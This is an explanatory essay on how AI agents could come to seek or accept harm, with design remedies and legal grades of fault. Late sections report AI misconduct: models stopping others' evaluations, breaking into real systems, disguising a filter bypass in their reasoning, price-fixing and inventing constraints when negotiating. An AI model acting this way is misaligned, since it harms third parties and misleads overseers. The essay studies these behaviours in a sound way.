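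An agent that works this way could still come to seek a harm. If it had already planned the pipeline and then considered adding a false alarm to drive out the inspectors, it would add the alarm if doing so raised the plan's expected utility. The harm would be easy to identify as a means, because the alarm would have no other purpose. If the agent instead considered replacing the pipeline with wells, that single change would both lower the cost and drive out the inspectors, and an observer would again have to work out how much each effect had contributed to the choice.

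## Writing the distinction into what the agent maximizes

A designer who doesn't want an agent to seek harm can change its objective so that the harm brings it no benefit. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this. The designer marks some variables as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do damage by manipulating them. The agent then scores each action *a* as though those variables would take the values they would have had under some default action *ā*:

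$$\text{Score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

Here *Z* stands for the delicate variables and *Z_ā* for their values under the default action. All other variables respond to the agent's action *a* as usual. Because *Z_ā* is the same whatever the agent does, the agent can't raise its score by changing *Z*. So it has no control incentive on the delicate variables, and by the path criterion it doesn't intend any change in them.

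Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary maximizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate and the agent scores its plans as though the person will stay put, pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, benefiting from a harm it had no incentive to cause.

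### The drilling agent with a new objective

Suppose the inspectors again have a 5 per cent chance of shutting any plant, and a drought would drive them out. The designers mark the inspectors' presence as delicate and make doing nothing the default. The agent now scores every plan as though the inspectors will stay. It still drills, because the wells score 85 and the pipeline 75. The town loses its water, the inspectors leave, and the plant's actual total is 90.

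In the near tie, where both plans cost 15 and the risk of a shutdown is 0.5 per cent, both score 84.5. The inspectors' departure no longer decides the choice, and the agent would choose the pipeline if it were even slightly cheaper. But a tie doesn't protect the town, since the agent may pick either plan.

The new objective does change what the agent will do to make the harm happen. If the inspectors move to a hotel with its own water, the agent leaves them alone, because a false chemical alarm would subtract 3 from its score and add nothing.

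This approach protects people only if the delicate variables are also *stable* in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that an agent with no motive to change them is unlikely to damage them. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. The town's water supply isn't stable, because ordinary drilling empties it.

They found the same problem in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever topics it shows them. Marking users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy. The preferences still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

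A path-specific objective can also remove a deterrent. If the government fined the plant 11 for a drought, drilling would be worth 79, and an ordinary maximizer would build the pipeline, which is worth 80. If the designers marked the drought itself as delicate, the agent would ignore the fine along with any benefits of the drought, score drilling at 90 and drill. The designers could avoid this by cutting only the arrow from the drought to the inspectors and leaving the arrow to the fine in place.

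### Penalizing side effects

Another approach is to penalize an agent for changing the world, whatever its reasons. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Let *Q_i(s, a)* be the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

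$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *R* is its ordinary reward and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later avoided many side effects in larger environments with a single random goal.

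The baseline matters because a poor one creates unwanted incentives. If the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent would have a reason to stop clocks, because their movement would count as a change. If it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away to return to the baseline. Turner and colleagues therefore make a new comparison at each step between acting and doing nothing. Even then, comparing only immediate effects can miss slow ones, such as a drought that sets in weeks after drilling, so the agent has to compare predicted futures.

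They penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escape. But penalizing gains can also impede desirable changes, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out. A more recent design, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), keeps the step-by-step baseline but penalizes only negative changes.

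The penalty doesn't depend on the agent's main goal, so a given change gets the same penalty whether or not it serves that goal. To compare the two approaches, suppose the penalty is 20 for the wells and zero for the pipeline.

| Objective | Wells, 5% risk | Pipeline, 5% risk | Wells, near tie | Pipeline, near tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75 | 85 | 84.5 |
| Path-specific | 85 | 75 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
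| With penalty | 70 | 75 | 65 | 84.5 |

Only the penalty saves the town in both cases. But it doesn't remove the incentive to harm, which returns when the stakes are higher. If the inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of shutting the plant and the penalty stayed at 20, drilling would be worth 70 and the pipeline 50. If the drought then failed to occur, the agent would spend up to 10 to cause it. An agent with the path-specific objective would also drill, but would spend nothing to cause a drought.

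The penalty also depends on the agent's own abilities, not on the town's welfare. If none of the auxiliary goals were related to groundwater, the agent might receive no penalty for drying up the town.

Recent experiments with language models have used more direct penalties. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents asked one another for favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. Penalizing that damage reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of all favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes steps that break a checkable rule, such as repeating a request that someone has just refused, while still rewarding the final result. Agents trained this way broke almost no rules and kept a high success rate. Agents rewarded only for results also learned the tasks, but they broke the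 rules.

### Checking a plan against double effect

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) leaves the agent's objective unchanged and tests each action before the agent takes it. An action passes if it meets the traditional conditions of double effect, except that a net utility above a set threshold replaces the requirement of a proportionately grave reason. The paper adds that the agent should wish it didn't have to act at all, but leaves this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

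To check whether a harm is a means, the program deletes all its information about the people and things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means. In one simulation, a trolley is heading for two people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one person. Without that person, diverting the trolley would still save the two, so the action passes. In another, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. Without that person, the trolley doesn't stop, so the action fails.

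This check catches opportunistic harm but misses eliminative harm. If the program deletes its information about the inspectors, the plant stays open, so the check doesn't count their loss of water as a means to keeping it open. The explorers who blow up the man blocking the cave would pass for the same reason.

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a version by Berreby and colleagues that forbids any action causing a bad effect that leads to a good one. This rule does catch the inspector case, but it would forbid far too much, because nearly every harm in a detailed causal model leads to something good.

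Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also need to know the agent's intentions to check that it intends no bad effect. They argue that we can't always work out intentions from a utility function. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but they don't intend to win it because they know how unlikely it is. This example shows that intentions depend on beliefs as well as utilities, which the outcome-fixing test already allows for.

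Their other example is a pair of self-driving cars with the same utility function. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. If the cars did nothing but maximize utility, that liking would have to appear in the car's utility function, so the two functions would differ. The separate record of intentions is more useful for a planner that starts from an explicit goal. The check also cannot handle uncertainty.

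### Constraints with infinite weight

The simplest way to put such a check into a utility function is to give every plan that fails it a value of minus infinity, as *Bounded Morality* (2026) does for moral rules in general. This works when the agent knows exactly what each plan will do, but not under risk, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite.

Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20 per cent, 1 per cent and one in 100 million. If a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have the same expected utility. Similarly, if building the pipeline carried a one-in-a-million risk of cutting off a village's water, the agent would rank it no higher than drilling.

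In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) finds a problem with every simple rule for handling such risks. A rule against any risk of a violation would forbid almost every act, and one against only acts that are certain to cause a violation would forbid almost none. A rule that forbids only risks above a threshold can allow acts whose combined risk exceeds it. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could drill two wells that each had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of drying up the town, for a combined risk of about 1.6 per cent.

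Huemer also considers forbidding only *intended* harm, since people may know what they intend even when they can't be sure what will happen, but he doubts that they can be certain of their own intentions. This worry has less force for a maximizer whose designers can read its utilities and causal model. A path-specific objective avoids the problem of infinite weights because it only stops counting certain benefits and doesn't forbid anything.

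In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes that the agent calculate how seriously it expects each act to violate its duties, round the result, and use expected value to choose between acts that tie. A tiny risk of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people may not. To deal with repeated risks, Barrington suggests rounding more finely as they accumulate.

An agent that follows this rule no longer maximizes expected utility. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill and is aiming a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't fire. If any other chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her. The rule rounds the 1 per cent risk of killing her to zero, so Ronnie should fire. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should not fire,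 whichever it was, and no expected-utility maximizer chooses this way.

An agent whose constraint has a large but finite weight is still an expected-utility maximizer. If depriving the town of water lowered utility by 1,000, the pipeline's one-in-a-million risk of doing so would lower expected utility by only 0.001. But the constraint would no longer be absolute, because the agent would accept a risk of just under 1 per cent for a gain of 10.

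*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses finite weights to rank five terms: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting impact, and doing the task. The task reward has an upper limit, so a large enough gap between the weights keeps it from outweighing the terms above it. If the agent has to learn these terms, the chance of a violation in a single step is at most proportional to its errors in learning and planning. The impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation, so it also treats changes the agent seeks and incidental changes the same way.

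### Routes that the designers miss

A path-specific objective can backfire if the designers mark the wrong variable. Suppose they mark the town's water as delicate but not the inspectors' presence. With the 5 per cent risk, the agent scores drilling as though the taps will keep running and the inspectors will stay. Adding a false alarm increases the score from 85 to 87, so the agent raises one. The original agent would not have done so, because it knew the drought would drive the inspectors out anyway.

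If the designers mark the inspectors' presence instead, the agent might make the inspectors too ill to work. Marking the shutdown itself would remove the incentive for all such interference, but also for some useful actions, such as repairing a leak that the inspectors might find, because avoiding a shutdown would no longer improve the agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the causal diagram is hard and that deciding what is delicate is an ethical decision. Experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

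Rules have similar gaps. Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. One of his designs pairs a maximizer with a second module that vetoes unacceptable plans. The maximizer would learn which plans the module vetoes, and could also learn which harmful plans it lets through.

*MONA* (2025) closes many routes without listing them, by training an agent to maximize only the reward from its current step, which includes an overseer's approval. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner can have one on all of them. If the drought took several steps to drive the inspectors out, their departure would add nothing to the agent's reward for drilling. But the agent has a control incentive on the approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about what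 the wells would do.

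## Grades of criminal fault applied to harm by AI

Designers use path-specific objectives and penalties to prevent harm. Once harm has happened, criminal courts have to decide how much fault to assign, and lawyers have developed finer grades for this than "sought" and "incidental". The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have partly adopted, has four. For a harmful result, they are roughly:

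- *Purpose*: causing the result was the person's conscious object.
- *Knowledge*: the person was aware that the result was practically certain.
- *Recklessness*: the person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result.
- *Negligence*: the person was unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that the definition of a crime typically sets the lowest grade of fault that is enough for a conviction. English judges have preferred to leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury, but they have a rule for side effects, from the murder case *R v Woollin*. Jurors may conclude that a defendant intended a death he wasn't aiming at only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he appreciated this. This rule is the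 modern, narrower form of Bentham's oblique intention.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, illustrates the rule with a man who places a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

Under Duff's test, an agent directly intends an effect only if he would think the act had failed without it. The bomber doesn't directly intend the deaths, because he would have got what he wanted if the passengers somehow survived and the insurer still paid. He kills knowingly but not purposely under the Model Penal Code, though a jury applying the English rule can still find that he intended to kill.

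The English rule can therefore treat a virtually certain side effect like a means. The distinction matters more when the harm is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill, while someone who creates an equally small risk of death as a side effect is reckless at most.

### The grades as facts about a maximizer

Three of the four grades correspond at least partly to facts about an expected-utility maximizer. Purpose depends on which outcomes gave the agent a reason to choose its plan. Duff's test for purpose works poorly for a maximizer, but the outcome-fixing test can replace it. Knowledge depends on whether the agent's model gave the harm a probability near 1. Recklessness requires a substantial probability in that model and a judgement that the risk was unjustified. The exception is negligence, which depends on the model lacking something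 it should have included.

The first problem with these grades arises when an agent gives the harm no weight. The original drilling agent drills for the same reason whether the chance of a drought is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. As that chance rose, the agent's grade of fault could go from no fault to recklessness and then to knowledge, even though only its prediction would have changed.

For an agent whose utilities we don't know, the probability is more informative. Let *L* be drilling's lead over the pipeline before we count the harm, let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the harm, and let *w* be the amount by which the harm would lower its utility. The agent drills only if *pw* is no greater than *L*, so

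$$w \le \frac{L}{p}$$

Suppose an agent prefers drilling to its best alternative by 10 units of utility, before counting the harm from a possible drought. If it drills at a 1 per cent risk of drought, it might still care enough about the town for a drought to lower its utility by 1,000. If it drills when the drought is certain, the drought can't lower its utility by more than 10. This may be part of why we blame people more when they were sure of the harm, since acting despite certainty shows how little the harm mattered to them. We don't need that evidence when we can read an agent's utility function.

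The word "unjustified" is also hard to apply to a maximizer. By its own utility function, a maximizer never takes an unjustified risk, because it takes a risk only when no other plan has a higher expected utility. The standard therefore has to come from outside the agent. If officials valued the town's water at 1,000, saving 10 by drilling would justify a risk of up to 1 per cent, and an agent that drilled at a 5 per cent risk would be reckless by their standard. The agent could know this standard and still give it no weight.

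Human defendants can also reject the standard a court applies to them, and thinking that a risk was worth taking is not a defence in itself. But a person who "consciously disregards" a risk has normally noticed a reason for caution and set it aside, whereas the indifferent agent's model only contains a number for the risk, which does not affect its choice.

An agent that is indifferent to the town may never estimate the probability of a drought. If its computing time is limited, it gains nothing by estimating the probability of a harm that can't change how it ranks its options. The grades of fault then produce a perverse result. An agent that gives the town's welfare a little weight checks, learns that drilling is certain to cause a drought, and causes it knowingly if the benefit is large enough, whereas a wholly indifferent agent never checks and is at most negligent.

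Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. But the doctrine applies to people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it, so it would not cover an agent that has never considered a possible harm. Ashton notes that model-free learning algorithms may not explicitly predict any results of their actions. He also suggests that an algorithm could escape a finding of intent by misjudging how likely a result was.

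The last grade, negligence, requires a standard for what the agent's model should have contained. Suppose a public survey shows that the plant and the town draw on the same groundwater. If the survey was in the agent's files, we can reasonably say the agent should have predicted the drought. If the designers left the survey out to save money, the fault seems to be theirs. If nobody could have known about the shared groundwater, nobody was negligent. Ashton asks whether courts will need a "reasonable algorithm" to compare the agent with, as they now compare people with a reasonable person. A standard based on what an ordinary person would foresee might be too low for a system that can read every published survey.

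### Ashton's definitions for algorithms

Ashton wants a definition of intent that follows existing law, because he thinks it would protect programmers from legal action better than one based on psychology or ethics. The cases and draft statutes he reviews set several requirements for direct intention:

- The agent must aim at the result but need not desire it. A patient may dread having a tooth pulled and still intend it.
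- The agent intends its means. In a 1960 case, an English court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.
- The result need not be likely.
- What matters is what the agent itself foresaw.
- The agent can intend something impossible if it believes that it is possible.

The outcome-fixing test appears to meet all five, since it relies on the agent's own utilities and model of the world. However, it doesn't cover oblique intention, and Ashton expects algorithms to cause criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim.

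In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to the case of a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to him, a shopping trip is worth 1, and the deaths subtract 20, so planting the bomb is worth 80. If he were guaranteed the payout whatever he did, he would go shopping instead, which would then be worth 101. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth −19 and he would still plant the bomb. Under the definition, he therefore intends to get the payout but not to kill.

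Ashton then adds a separate definition for side effects. Let *h* be a side effect of action *a*, let *g* be the result that the agent directly intends, and let *C* be a threshold between 0 and 1. The agent obliquely intends *h* if either of these holds:

$$P_a(h) > C \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_a(h \mid g) > C$$

The first condition requires the side effect to be likely overall, and the second requires it to be likely if the agent achieves its aim. Ashton shows why both are useful with the example of a bomb that has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably live, so the first condition fails at any high threshold. The second condition holds because the insurer pays only if the bomb explodes, which would kill the passengers.

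The second condition follows a Law Commission proposal, under which a person intends a side effect if he knows it would occur in the ordinary course of events if he achieved his purpose. The Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge instead requires practical certainty that the *conduct* will cause the result, so the man with the unreliable bomb seems to be merely reckless about the deaths.

The same difference can arise for the drilling agent. Suppose there is no pipeline, the wells have a 20 per cent chance of reaching water, and the town loses its supply if and only if they do. Drilling is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the agent drills. It doesn't know that it will cause a drought, but it knows its plan can't succeed without one. Ashton's definition counts the drought as obliquely intended. This seems right, because a low chance of success shouldn't excuse a harm that always accompanies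 success.

Neither condition mentions the agent's utility, which makes the definition easier to apply. A court would hardly need to know the agent's aim to apply the first condition, though it would need to for the second. The definition also covers every likely side effect, harmful or not, so it implies, as Ashton acknowledges, that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping. Someone still has to decide which side effects are harms and how high to set *C*.

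Some foreseen harms also need an exemption. Ashton describes a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury but the fire would kill the child. One proposal is that people don't obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid. Ashton's formal version therefore excludes any side effect that is the opposite of something the agent directly intends. This wouldn't exempt the drilling agent, even if it had to pay a fine for the drought, because it doesn't drill to keep the town's taps running.

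### Attributing intention without a guilty mind

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay doubt that courts need to find intentions inside an AI system. They argue that legal intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. For a specific purpose, such as resolving a contract or product-liability claim, a court could therefore treat an AI system's actions as intentional and hold the people who built or deployed it responsible.

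They propose five factors for deciding when to do this: how much initiative the system takes, whether it persists in pursuing a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky its setting is. A system could meet the standard for one area of law but not another.

To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay gave an AI agent a programming task and obstructed its work with missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its approach but never replaced the goal. In a second experiment, pairs of agents negotiated software licences 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

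The first experiment is good evidence that the agent pursued its assigned goal, but it doesn't help distinguish means from side effects. A drilling agent that needs the drought and one that doesn't would both keep trying to cool the plant after a pump failed. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to prevent the drought and see which agent tried to bring it about again. The invented budget limits come closer to showing harm used as a means, because misleading the other side was a way of getting a better price.

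Two of the factors, that nobody can explain the system's behaviour and that children use the system, have even less to do with its plan. Neither makes the behaviour more purposeful. Both may be good reasons to make a company pay for the harm, but an engineer could not learn from the resulting finding of "intent" what the system was trying to do.

Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal law. They reject attributing guilt to the AI system itself and would ask instead whether people were reckless in deploying it. As evidence grows that AI agents work around obstacles, developers will find it harder to say they were unaware of the risk. Gervais and Nay suggest that negligence may then be the right grade only for new uses or abilities whose risks nobody has yet documented.

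### What Anthropic calls reckless

AI developers already use some of these words. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) uses "recklessness" as shorthand for cases where a model appears to ignore explicit or commonsense safety constraints. Anthropic adds that it generally does not use the term to imply anything about the model's reasoning or risk assessment. In one example, a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation. Despite warnings to be careful, the model stopped similar evaluations that other people were running.

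In law, that last detail would be only the start of the inquiry. If the model predicted that other people would lose their work, it acted recklessly or knowingly. If it never considered the possibility, it was at most negligent. Anthropic uses the word for both cases.

Anthropic's tests also focus on conduct. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5, the company took records of coding sessions in which its models had been destructive without proper permission, cut each record off just before the damage, and had several models continue from there. An AI judge scored the results after seeing only the models' actions, not their reasoning. Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Claude Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to affect more. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, which makes it less reckless by the company's definition,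 regardless of what it predicts about harm.

The Mythos 5 system card's summary states that the model is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are "transgressive" as it takes them, but the detailed findings limit this to some cases. In one test, the model's written reasoning described a step as a check on whether the network was working, while a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words described it as a trick to get past a filter. Anthropic warns that such tools can produce false descriptions, and that even a correct one may show only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on it.

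Even if we accept the finding, it is about awareness of breaking a rule, whereas legal recklessness requires awareness of a risk of harm. The drilling agent could know that it has no permit without foreseeing that the town will run dry, or it could predict the drought exactly and have a valid permit. Awareness of breaking a rule also doesn't show that anyone's loss was useful to the model.

The investigation of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises provides more evidence of how the models judged the risk. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Besides recklessness, Anthropic found "biased reasoning", in which a model misread or disregarded signs that its surroundings were real.

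Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic calls the model's assessment "negligent" because the model never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

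That word fits the legal grade if the model sincerely believed it was acting in a simulation. But investigators replayed the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. At a point shortly after it had committed to its plan, up to about 88 per cent of answers acknowledged that they might. Almost none did at the point where it carried the plan out. The earlier answers suggest recklessness, while the later ones suggest negligence or perhaps something like wilful blindness. The answers also varied with the wording of the question and whether investigators described the question as private, so they are uncertain evidence of what the model believed at either point.

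Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A human professional who honestly made that mistake might argue that the risk had seemed justified, but Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it had permission.

"Reckless" is too mild a grade for some AI behaviour. Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, ran a simulated vending business for the testing company Andon Labs. It described price-fixing as unethical and illegal, "even in a simulation", and then did it anyway. Higher prices were its means to a profit, so the nearest legal grade is purpose.

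### Blame and risk

Grades of fault rank agents by blame, not by how much harm to expect from them. An agent that purposely takes a 1 per cent chance of hurting one person gets a higher grade than one that negligently floods a valley. The grades don't account for how many people the harm affects, how often the agent has a chance to cause it, or whether the harm is reversible.

The grades might still help people choose a remedy if agents with the same grade responded to the same measures. The table tests this with five agents that all drill. In each case, a drought is actually certain, drilling is worth 90 before the agent counts the drought, and the pipeline is worth 80.

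| Drought's effect on the agent's utility | Probability the agent gives it | Nearest grade | What the agent does once it learns that the drought is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | Purpose | Drills (already knew) |
| 0 | 1 | Knowledge | Drills (already knew) |
| −15 | 0.5 | Recklessness | Builds the pipeline |
| −15 | 0 | Negligence | Builds the pipeline |
| 0 | 0 | Negligence | Drills |

The third agent drills because it values drilling at 90 − 0.5 × 15 = 82.5. Once it knows that the drought is certain, that value falls to 75 and it switches away from drilling. The fourth and fifth agents are both negligent before they learn of the drought. When told about it, the fourth also switches, but the fifth still drills and the town still loses its water. The news only changes the fifth agent's grade from negligence to knowledge.

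Purpose is the most useful grade for choosing a remedy, because only the first agent has a reason to stop the government's water trucks. It will also keep looking for ways to make the harm more likely, so the danger is greater than the risk on its first attempt. The same is true of the long-distance assassin, who may move closer and fire again, and of the agents that fight over shared workspaces, if they shut down rivals to free up resources.

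For grades of fault below purpose, it is more useful to know what would change the agent's choice. Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from there. At one decision point, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the system was real, the model always abandoned that route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

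Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system in about 69 per cent of unedited replays and in about 67 per cent when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An operator deciding how to supervise the two models would learn more from these differences than from Anthropic's description of both as reckless.
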